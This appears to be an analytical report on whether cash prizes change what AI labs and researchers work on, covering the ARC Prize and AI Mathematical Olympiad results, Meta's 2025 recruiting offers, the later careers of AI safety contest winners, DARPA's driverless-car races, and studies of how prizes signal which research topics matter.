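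The 2026 contest offered $2 million, and the foundation announced the results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report for the news site Paktechstan. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Chen received about $450,000 across the contest's tracks. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but no one claimed that version's $700,000 grand prize. The foundation awarded nearly $1 million in total.

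The labs had passed the 85% mark months earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Could it win the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest winner | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Late 2025 | 54% | About $30 | No |
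| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.2% | – | No |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | – | No |
| 2026 contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% | – | Yes |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because the foundation keeps a separate set of puzzles for the contest.

The labs also put staff time into ARC-AGI-3, though they could expect no prize for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6's low scores. Its researchers found that the model did much better if it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material to make room for new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard test, which cost $26,000 to run. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 100% with OpenAI's preferred settings, but only 70.3%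 with the standard ones.

GPT-6.2 was ineligible for the $700,000 whatever its score, because OpenAI would have had to publish a model that runs on the contest's hardware. Giving away its best model could cost OpenAI billions in sales, so the contest was a poor test of whether a lab would work for cash. A lab could have built a small, open system for the contest, but none of the leading labs is among the 2025 prize-winners or the 2026 winners named in the published results.

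The prize money did pay for a kind of work that the labs were not doing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for 12 hours on four modest graphics chips. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at lower precision so that it would fit on the chips. The entry scored 87% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and, using a single larger chip, 76% on the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Labs also work to cut costs, but they rarely publish the results for anyone to use.

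It is unclear how much of this work the prize caused. The number of teams rose from 1,455 to 8,466, though the 2026 figure covers two competitions and may count some teams twice. Before the launch, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set out a rise in the guaranteed first prize for ARC-AGI-2 from $25,000 to $425,000. But open models and coding agents also improved greatly over the same year, which made entering much easier.

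Some researchers at rich companies did enter. The 2025 winners were Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who belong to a team of contest specialists at NVIDIA, according to the company. Their $25,000 prize was trivial for the world's largest chipmaker, but NVIDIA got to show publicly what small open models can do on its chips. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a Samsung researcher, won that year's $50,000 top paper prize for a tiny model that solved 45% of the original ARC puzzles. Samsung researchers publish such work anyway, so entering took little extra effort.

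### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The largest prize in this group, the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, has had a similar result. The trading firm XTX Markets announced it in November 2023. The firm reserved $5 million for the first openly shared AI model to perform at the level of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. The rest was for progress toward that level.

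Numina, a non-profit that worked with the model-sharing company Hugging Face, won the first progress prize of $131,072 in 2024 with a model that solved 29 of 50 problems. An NVIDIA team won the second, worth $262,144, in 2025 by solving 34 of 50 problems. Both contests limited computing power, as the ARC Prize does. Without those limits, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 40 of 50 problems from the second contest when the organisers tested it.

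The labs instead tested their systems on the Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024. In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold, each with 35 points out of 42. Neither lab released the model it used, so neither could claim the $5 million prize.

The $5 million prize would have been a good return on the work for a lab that wanted money and lost nothing by sharing its model. OpenAI and Google evidently valued keeping their models private more than the prize, which fits the ARC results. Hugging Face and NVIDIA, which did enter, had less to lose because open models bring users to Hugging Face and help NVIDIA sell chips.

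A safety sponsor faces the same difficulty because it will usually want to publish the winning method so that every lab can use it. Publishing a method that is easy to separate from the lab's model, such as a new test or a way of training a monitor, may do the lab little harm. If the method depends on the internal details of a commercial model, the prize has to compensate the lab for revealing them as well as for doing the work.

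### Sums that labs do notice

Labs will adapt their products for large customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The contract Anthropic put at risk had a maximum value nearly seven times the AI Cyber Challenge's prize money. To change a lab's course, a prize would have to outweigh commitments like this as well as revenue.

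No public evidence shows that a prize-sized sum has changed what a frontier lab works on. But the evidence is limited to a few contests with prizes that were tiny by the labs' standards, and two of those contests effectively barred the labs' best models. Nobody has offered a lab $1 billion for a safety result, and a lab that changed its plans for a prize might not announce it.

### Meta's hiring campaign

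Individual researchers are easier to sway with money than companies are, as Meta demonstrated in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was disappointed with Meta's latest models and set out to hire a new research team from competitors. In June Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the team.

That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior roles came with offers of that size. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that the three had received $100 million bonuses.

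Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman could make Meta look desperate and his own staff look loyal, while Bosworth had to reassure employees who had received no such offers.

Later in June Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in a memo, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Meta's offers had therefore moved some highly regarded researchers within weeks. Meta also offered huge computing resources and direct access to Zuckerberg, which may have mattered as much as the pay.

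The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had co-founded a start-up, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years. Zuckerberg then met him and raised the offer to about $250 million, with as much as $100 million possibly paid in the first year, and Deitke accepted. The second offer was more than eight times the total prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge. The meeting may also have influenced his decision, so the case doesn't show the effect of money alone.

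Other researchers refused at first. Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, and that none had accepted. Most of the offers were between $200 million and $500 million over four years, and one was for more than $1 billion. According to the Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch later joined Meta, in October, on undisclosed terms.

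Refusing Meta's offers was not necessarily a financial sacrifice. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so any shares an employee held throughout that period roughly tripled in value. The founders of Thinking Machines also had large stakes in their company, which investors valued at $12 billion in July 2025. Some people may have refused because they believed in their employer's mission, and others because staying made financial sense.

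Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that some of his staff had turned Meta down and that a few would not talk to Zuckerberg. He refused to match individual offers because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Before Meta's recruiting campaign, the venture capital firm SignalFire had found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures don't show whether people stayed out of loyalty or because they expected their shares to become more valuable.

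OpenAI responded by reviewing its researchers' pay and, in August 2025, giving special bonuses to about 1,000 technical staff, reportedly worth millions of dollars for some of them. Paying staff to stay also raises the amount that anyone trying to hire them away, including a prize sponsor, must offer for them to break even.

Large pay packages did not always keep people at Meta. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month. The recruit whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after about a year, presumably before most of the stock had vested.

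Meta's recruiting campaign is fairly good evidence that some researchers will change labs for money, but it does not show how many. Journalists got the figures mostly from unnamed sources and covered spectacular offers rather than ordinary ones. No public count exists of the people who received offers, so nobody outside Meta can calculate what share accepted at each level of pay. The recruits also kept doing much the same work, with ample computing power and guaranteed pay, whereas a researcher pursuing a safety prize would have to change topic and go without both.

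### Researchers who accept less

Some scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer. The best-known study of this, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by the economist Scott Stern, compared job offers to biologists with doctorates. Some employers would let them pursue and publish their own research, while others would not.

Stern compared job offers made to the same person, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between different scientists. Offers that allowed publication paid about 25% less. This difference appeared only after he adjusted for who received the offer, which suggests that differences in ability had hidden it.

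The study used a small sample of biologists from the 1990s, with ordinary salaries. It measured what employers offered, so it cannot show the lowest pay any particular scientist would have accepted. Jobs with more freedom may also differ in other ways, such as security or location. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later surveyed about 1,900 doctoral students and found that some wanted much more pay to give up publishing, while others wanted only a little more.

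A researcher willing to give up 25% of their pay for the freedom to publish would find a job with that freedom at $960,000 as attractive as one without it at $1.28 million, Anthropic's average. That is still far more than a non-profit or a government can pay. A preference of that size also could not explain why anyone would refuse Meta's largest offers, since Deitke's package came to more than $60 million a year, nearly 50 times Anthropic's average.

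Concern about AI risk may be a stronger motive than the freedom to publish. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

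Amodei has reportedly worried that some of Anthropic's employees now put money before the company's mission. If he is right, a rising share price may be changing who joins the company or why people stay.

The resignations show that some people will give up lab pay for reasons of conscience. But these companies have thousands of employees, so a few public departures are weak evidence about the typical researcher. People who have already sold millions of dollars of stock can also afford to leave more easily than a recent recruit.

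Former lab staff could be good candidates for a prize, because they no longer have lab pay to lose. Suppose five of them could each earn $200,000 a year at a non-profit and need little computing. Competing for a year would cost them $1 million in forgone pay, compared with $6.4 million for five average Anthropic employees. With a one-in-five chance of winning, they would need a $5 million prize to break even on average, while the Anthropic employees would need $32 million. They would have much of the same experience, though not their former employer's models or data.

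### A certain offer and a chance of winning

Meta's recruits knew they would be paid, whereas people who enter a prize competition have only a chance of winning. When a lot of money is at stake, most people value such a chance below its average payout.

For a researcher with $5 million in savings who could earn $1.28 million by staying at a lab for another year, a one-in-five chance at a prize matches that pay on average only if the researcher's share of the purse is $6.4 million. If the researcher values each doubling of wealth equally, as in the earlier model of caution, the share must be $10.6 million. An equally cautious researcher with $20 million in savings would need $7.3 million. Caution therefore raises the required share less for the richest researchers, who are also likely to have the best-paid alternatives.

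Experiments support the idea that people often prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble worth more on average. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of the participants chose the guaranteed sum. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were not AI researchers deciding about their careers.

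No study appears to have offered frontier researchers a choice between a salary and a prize. It is reasonable to infer from people's behavior in other settings that a chance of winning money would influence them less than a firm offer, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Start-ups are the main counterexample. Researchers regularly leave well-paid jobs to found companies that will probably fail, and Murati's co-founders did so while Meta and others were bidding for people like them. But investors pay a founder's salary and compute bill from the start, and the founder can often sell some shares before the company succeeds or fails. A prize that paid its entrants' costs along the way would offer much the same protection, but it would then be partly a grant.

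People also treat small stakes differently. Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between 5 pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000, which is also worth 5 on average, and 72% chose the gamble. A prize is more like that gamble for someone who can enter with a spare month and a few hundred euros of computing, but entering is more like turning down the certain 3,000 for someone who must leave a lab to do it.

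## Who enters AI safety prizes, and does the field keep them?

The known winners of AI safety contests are mostly students, academics and independent researchers, with a few lab employees. Several later took jobs in the field, but many were already heading there. No sponsor appears to have measured how many researchers its prizes added to the field.

### Students, academics and lab staff

An early contest, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–19, quickly ran short of entrants. According to the online forum LessWrong, the first round drew 40 entries and the next three drew 37, 12 and 10. The organisers cited a lack of prestige and the time it took to run the contest. One participant suspected that newcomers had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were. A member of LessWrong's staff thought a winning entry would take a month, which he could not spare from his job, and noticed that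 the winners seemed able to work on alignment full time. One winner replied that he had worked on his entry in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on molecule design.

Spare time mattered in the ELK contest too. When the Alignment Research Center announced it in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader with other commitments found it easier to spread the work over a couple of weeks, but might have finished sooner if there had been a firm deadline. The first 25 entrants submitted 30 proposals. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Sam Marks, then a Harvard doctoral student in mathematics, who won $20,000, and Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000.

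Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he had not been on the center's board. He estimated that his proposals took 20 to 30 hours, so the prize would have paid about $600 an hour. An average Anthropic employee costs about $640 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year. So a small prize can match lab pay for a quick entrant who is confident of winning, though most ELK proposals won nothing.

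Students are easier to attract. In 2022 a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for clear summaries of existing alignment research, with most awards worth $250 or $500. It received 48 entries from 26 universities, including only five from Berkeley, but most of those five were from people who had never had contact with the group. An earlier, smaller contest there drew seven entries and introduced two talented computer science students to AI safety.

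AI Alignment Awards, a contest on two technical problems, received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The winners included a philosopher, an independent researcher and four Anthropic employees. The Anthropic employees won a $6,000 prize for a paper on using language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. They had written it as part of their jobs, so the prize probably didn't change what they worked on. The organisers said they had not designed the contest to attract established researchers.

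Small companies enter mainly when the work could lead to a product, as in DARPA's software-security contest.

### Winners' later jobs

The table follows eight people who won money in three of these contests.

| Winner | Contest | Position at the time | Later worked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | ELK | Doctoral student, Harvard | Anthropic |
| Jacob Hilton | ELK | Researcher, OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
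| Elliott Thornley | AI Alignment Awards | Philosopher, Oxford | MIT |
| Karina Nguyen | AI Alignment Awards | Anthropic employee | OpenAI |
| Jan Betley | AI Alignment Awards (honourable mention) | – | Truthful AI, a safety non-profit |
| Adam Khoja | Berkeley summaries | Student, Berkeley | Center for AI Safety |
| Gabriel Wu | Berkeley summaries | Student, Harvard | OpenAI |
| Callum McDougall | Berkeley summaries | Student, Cambridge | Google DeepMind |

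Of these eight winners, four went to frontier labs, three to safety organisations and one to another university. None left the field, but this is weak evidence about winners in general, because the three contests made about 85 awards and these eight are among the best-known recipients. Someone who won $5,000 and went back to an unrelated career would be much harder to trace.

The prizes also may not have caused these careers. Hilton and Nguyen already worked at labs. A prize is more likely to have influenced Thornley's career, because he had mostly studied ethics and then published further work on his prize topic, how to design AI agents that do not resist being shut down. But he also held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which could have had the same effect.

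For students, a prize may matter most as a credential. After the Berkeley contest, people who wanted to invite the winners to events asked the organiser for their names. The researcher whose essay had inspired the contest thought the first-place winner, Khoja, was at about the right level for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. Such a prize can speed up a career even if the winner would have joined the field eventually.

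### Why outsiders sometimes win

Recruiting newcomers is one reason to open a contest to everyone. Another is that outsiders may be better at solving problems that a field's experts are stuck on. The main evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash for solutions to scientific problems. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from 26 companies, whose own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. The average prize was about $30,000. More than 14,000 people read the full details of at least one problem, and 993 submitted solutions. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems.

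Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants to rate how far the problem was from their own expertise, from one to seven. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after adjusting for hours spent and other differences, so entrants at the far end of the scale had about 21% higher odds than those at the near end. Women were also 23% more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment, which might leave them with less conventional approaches.

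Both results come from a survey of 320 entrants. Only 39 of them had won, and seven of those winners were women. The estimate for distance is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most studies use.

The proposed explanation is that experts in a field tend to try the same methods, so if some of them fail to solve a problem, the rest will probably fail too. In one case, a physicist solved a company's chemical engineering problem by applying electromagnetism. Most outsiders' methods will not help, so the sponsor needs many entrants to find one that does. This fits the evidence from TopCoder, where larger groups seemed to produce better top scores on problems that combined several fields.

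InnoCentive's outsiders tended to be trained scientists, however. About 65% of the entrants surveyed had doctorates, and specialists did slightly better than people with many scientific interests. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entries wholly or partly on existing solutions. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their entries, compared with 33 for other entrants.

The pay was poor for people with those qualifications. A typical problem had a 30% chance of paying out and drew ten solutions, which took about 43 hours each. If the solved problems carried average prizes, the companies paid roughly $20 for each hour of entrants' work. The entrants must have had spare time, enjoyed the problems or overestimated their chances.

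AI safety contests have not always brought in such varied ideas. The number and quality of the ELK proposals surprised the Alignment Research Center, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, and it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". Entrants were responding to the same long report, and many probably heard about the contest on the same few websites.

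Open Philanthropy's contest on AI forecasts had more success attracting an idea from another field. In a prize-winning essay, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow used economics to argue that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. A sponsor that wants such entries would do better to advertise to economists, physicists or mathematicians than to people who already read about AI safety.

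InnoCentive's companies could also test an outsider's unfamiliar approach in a laboratory, which is seldom possible for sponsors of alignment research.

### The DARPA Grand Challenges

The main precedent for using prizes to recruit people into a technical field is DARPA's series of races for driverless vehicles. DARPA wanted machines to replace soldiers in dangerous jobs such as driving supply convoys. DARPA (2014) says it designed the first race to reach beyond its usual contractors.

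| Race | Prizes | Finalists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | $1M | 15 | No vehicle finished the 142-mile desert course |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | $2M | 23 | Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford won |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | $2M, $1M and $500,000 | 11 | Six finished a course with traffic |

In DARPA's 2004 race, the best vehicle covered only about seven miles. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* reports that Stanford's car completed the 2005 course in just under seven hours. The 2007 race required vehicles to merge, park and cross junctions among other cars. Carnegie Mellon University won, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes over the three races and separately funded some teams' development in 2007.

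Google then hired many of the best people. In 2009 its co-founder Larry Page asked Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, to start a self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. New Equipment Digest reports that Thrun's first hires were all alumni of the Urban Challenge, including Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon and Mike Montemerlo from Stanford. Another was Anthony Levandowski, who had built a self-driving motorcycle, according to Business Insider's *How Google's self-driving car project rose from a crazy idea*. R&D World adds that people from Carnegie Mellon helped start two other self-driving companies, Cruise and Zoox.

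These leaders were already roboticists before the races. Thrun directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a trip across the United States. Some of this research would have continued without a prize.

The contest brought in some outsiders. David Hall, who ran the loudspeaker company Velodyne, entered the early races and then developed a spinning laser sensor that gave a vehicle a view in every direction. Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 used it. Hall is a good example of the distant expert in Jeppesen and Lakhani's theory, and he probably would not have started making sensors for cars without the race.

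The races also gave scattered groups a common deadline and showed employers who could build a working vehicle. Thrun later called the 2005 race "the birth moment of the modern self-driving car", though winning it may have influenced his view. Page already knew Thrun and might have backed him without the races, but Thrun would have had less evidence that the technology worked and fewer experienced people to hire.

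Timing helped too. General Motors, the main corporate sponsor of Carnegie Mellon's team, filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the recession cut research budgets across the car industry, but Google had plenty of money. If no rich company had wanted driverless cars that year, many of the contestants might have gone back to other work.

DARPA got less of what it wanted. Congress had set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. The army did not come close, and meanwhile many of the best-known contestants were building cars for Google.

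### When a frontier lab hires the winner

The same could happen to an AI safety sponsor. The sponsor might pay to find a talented newcomer, and a frontier lab might then offer that person several times what a non-profit can. The newcomer might then help make AI models more capable, which many sponsors would consider worse than recruiting no one.

A lab can gain even more by running its own programme. Anthropic says that over 40% of the first group in its fellowship for safety researchers later joined the company full-time. It has expanded the programme, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

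Independent programmes send fewer people to the labs. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows participants who stayed on for extra months of research. Most hoped to join a frontier lab, but the organisers found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, often independently, and 17% had not found a job. A rough count of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, found about 30 (4.5%) working at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

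A researcher who joins a lab is not necessarily lost to AI safety. Labs have the most capable models and large amounts of computing power, and they can change a product before its release. Marks, for example, has worked on interpretability and the detection of hidden objectives at Anthropic, which publishes some of this research for others to use. A sponsor who cares only about how much safety research gets done might be happy for a lab to pay the salary.

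That argument has limits. The lab decides what its staff work on and what they may publish, and it can close a safety team, as OpenAI did in 2024. The lab might also have hired somebody equally good for the same post, in which case the prize added little. And some work, such as testing models for a government or publicly criticising a lab's safety claims, needs people outside the labs, so each good researcher who joins a lab leaves one fewer to do it.

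A prize that identifies future lab staff also subsidizes the labs. Recruitment agencies commonly charge at least 20% of a new employee's first-year salary, or $70,000 for a junior researcher earning $350,000. A lab that finds the same person on a list of prize-winners pays nothing for the introduction. Sponsors could reasonably ask labs to contribute to the prize money, or could offer winners a year's funding to continue their work independently, though they could not prevent a winner from taking a better offer afterwards.

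### Cost per recruit

For a sponsor that mainly wants to recruit, the useful measure is the cost per person who joins the field because of the prize. No one seems to have measured this for any AI safety prize. The closest figure is an estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest with $50,000 in awards at a machine learning conference.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) puts the contest's total cost at $65,000, or about $300 per participant. It assumes that participating scientists, professors and doctoral students would shift 2% of their later research to the contest's topic. At that rate, shifting the equivalent of one full-time researcher would cost $15,000. The model's figure is higher because it also assumes that participating engineers would not change their research.

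The 2% is a guess, and the report says that most of its assumptions followed "a short moment of thought". It measures benefits in research years, weighted by factors such as the researcher's skill and the importance of the topic. In the model, the contest produced about twice as much benefit per dollar as paying a scientist for a year, and a social event at the same conference produced about 75 times as much per dollar as the contest. The model counted anyone who stayed at the event for more than five minutes. It seems unlikely that the $5,200 social event did more for research than the $65,000 contest, so the comparison may reflect the model's assumptions more than the value of prizes.

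Training programmes have somewhat better data. Holton and Yagudin assessed AI Safety Camp, in which newcomers spend a few weeks on a research project with a mentor. Of the 101 participants whose careers they looked up, 21 had published their first AI research after the camp. Excluding those with earlier experience in related research left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin estimated a conversion rate of 5–10% and a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

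The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and the directors of the firm that carried it out had attended the camp. Only four survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment research. On the more pessimistic assumption that it was pivotal for none of the people who did not respond, the conversion rate was 1.6%, and a new researcher would cost between about $38,000 and $190,000.

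| Programme | Cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $12,000–30,000 | Each new researcher, at a 5–10% conversion rate |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | At least $15,000 | Moving one full-time researcher's work, if the 2% guess is right |
| Grants for learning AI safety | $53,000 | A year's support, whether or not the person stays |
| MATS | At least $27,000 | Each participant's stipend and computing |

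MATS says that about 80% of its 446 alumni work in AI safety or security. At $27,000 per participant, it spends about $34,000 for each one who ends up in the field, not counting housing, meals and staff. But applicants to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and many would have found another way in, so the cost of each additional researcher must be higher. The programmes also serve people at different stages. A contest or short camp may interest a student who then needs MATS to become employable, and both programmes would count that student as a success.

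Prizes can be measured against the camp's figures. The ELK contest paid $274,000, so it would have needed to add between nine and 23 researchers to the field to match the camp's cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. AI Alignment Awards paid about $66,000 and would have needed two to six. Those numbers are possible, particularly for the second contest, but they leave out the cost of the organisers' time and the value of the research that the entrants produced.

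A sponsor could find out the real number fairly cheaply by asking entrants about their career plans before the contest and checking what they were doing two years later. It could also compare the lowest-ranked winners with the people who narrowly missed a prize. The two groups should be similar in ability, so if many more of the winners stayed in AI safety, the prize was probably the reason. The sponsor would still need the career data from all entrants, because this comparison would miss people who joined the field because of the contest but won nothing.

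## Do prizes signal importance and set research agendas?

A prize can influence researchers who never enter it, without the sponsor having to outbid their employers. In Victorian England, when an agricultural society offered a gold medal for a type of machine, inventors who had not entered its contests seem to have patented more machines of that type. In AI safety, a contest that paid out $55,000 produced test questions that researchers at OpenAI and Google later tried on their own models.

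### How signalling and agenda-setting work

*Signalling* matters most to people who cannot judge a problem for themselves. A physicist curious about AI safety may not know which problems the field considers important or whether anyone would notice a solution. If a well-known sponsor offers money for solving one, the physicist learns that informed people think it worth solving and that judges will read the answer. The offer is believable because the sponsor would lose money and some reputation by choosing a trivial problem. The physicist can act on this information without entering, for instance by suggesting the problem to a student.

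The recognition a prize brings can be worth more to the winner than the cash. Suppose a student has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem, and recognition for solving it would be worth $200,000 over a career. If people would notice the solution only a quarter of the time, recognition adds $5,000 to the student's expected gain. If a contest guarantees that they notice, recognition adds $20,000. The extra $15,000 equals the student's expected winnings from a $150,000 purse.

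*Agenda-setting* helps people who already want to work on a problem but are working separately. Each group tends to choose its own version of the problem, data and measure of success, which makes the results hard to compare. A prize sponsor can publish one task and one way to score it, so that newcomers know where to start and everyone can see which methods work best.

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. It released sample data and scored each entry on data it had kept back. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Spurring Innovation Through Competitions* reports that more than 5,000 teams submitted over 44,000 entries before one team won in 2009.

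### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year, where engineers tested ploughs, reapers and steam engines. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) links records of 15,032 inventions that competed for the society's prizes between 1839 and 1939 to British patents. Because the society announced its prizes a year ahead, Brunt and colleagues could compare types of machinery over time to see whether entries and patents rose when the society offered more for a particular type.

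The table gives the main estimates. Patent holders had to pay £50 by the end of the third year to keep a patent in force, so the number of renewed patents roughly indicates how many were valuable.

| Change in what the society offered | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash | +7% | Less than +1% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
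| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% | +23% |

The gold medal figures are the least certain, because the society announced only 16 gold medals in the period and often offered cash for the same machines. When Brunt and colleagues accounted for the cash prizes, the estimated effect of a gold medal on entry over the century fell to about 22% and was no longer statistically significant.

Doubling the number of cash prizes, at the same average value, brought in 23% more entrants, while raising the average value without adding prizes slightly reduced entry. The typical cash prize was about a third of the price of a single winning machine, so few people can have entered for the money alone. Manufacturers wanted what an official called "the Society's mark of approval", which helped them sell machines to farmers.

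Between 1856 and 1872, the society awarded prizes on a fixed three-year rotation, from tillage to harvesting to preparing crops and animal feed. It had set the order in 1855, so a burst of invention in one field could not have caused the prizes there. The effects on patents appear while this rotation was in place.

These effects do not appear over the full century, which is hard to explain. If the society had tended to pick busy fields in other years, the effect should have looked larger in those years. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation gave inventors more time to prepare, and that prizes may have carried less information as communications improved. But the predictable schedule could also have led inventors to hold back finished machines until prizes were offered for them, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

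The evidence for signalling comes from agricultural inventors who never entered the contest. In the rotation years, a gold medal raised the number of their renewed patents by an estimated 36%. These inventors could not have been seeking the medal, so Brunt and colleagues infer that it drew their attention to a promising field. Some may instead have patented ideas they would otherwise have kept secret, because they feared the contest would attract copiers.

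The prizes could also have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another without increasing invention overall. Brunt and colleagues found no clear sign of this among people who entered or patented repeatedly. In the 2011 version of their paper, they concluded that redirection could not explain the rise in patents. In the published version (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they wrote more cautiously that it could explain only part of the rise.

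### Scientific topics after a prize

Modern recognition prizes offer a much larger sample. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers about 2,900 awards made between 1970 and 2007 across 405 prizes, including the Turing Award for computer science. The study counted a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it, some of them before the award. This gave 11,539 topics.

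To estimate how those topics would have grown without a prize, they matched each one with five topics from the same discipline that had not won. They compared topics on six yearly measures: papers, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, scientists who stayed, newcomers, and stars from across the discipline. For each pair of topics, they squared the difference in the logarithm of each measure in each year and averaged the results over the prize year and the ten years before. They shortlisted up to 40 of the closest topics and chose five, so that the prizewinning and matched topics did not differ significantly on any measure in any of those years.

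Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had pulled well ahead:

| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who stayed | 55% |
| Newcomers | 37% |
| Star scientists | 47% |

The gap began to open in the year after the prize. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time.

Both groups had grown at the same rate for a decade, so the matching answers the simplest objection, that these topics were growing already. It cannot rule out that prize committees are good at spotting topics that are about to take off. Expert judges may know of unpublished results or see that a new instrument has made a problem easier. Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal.

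Another difficulty is that each award corresponds to about four topics on average, and the committee probably did not have most of them in mind. Some of the growth may reflect the winner's fame, or the winner's students starting their own groups. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew faster than the topics they were matched with.

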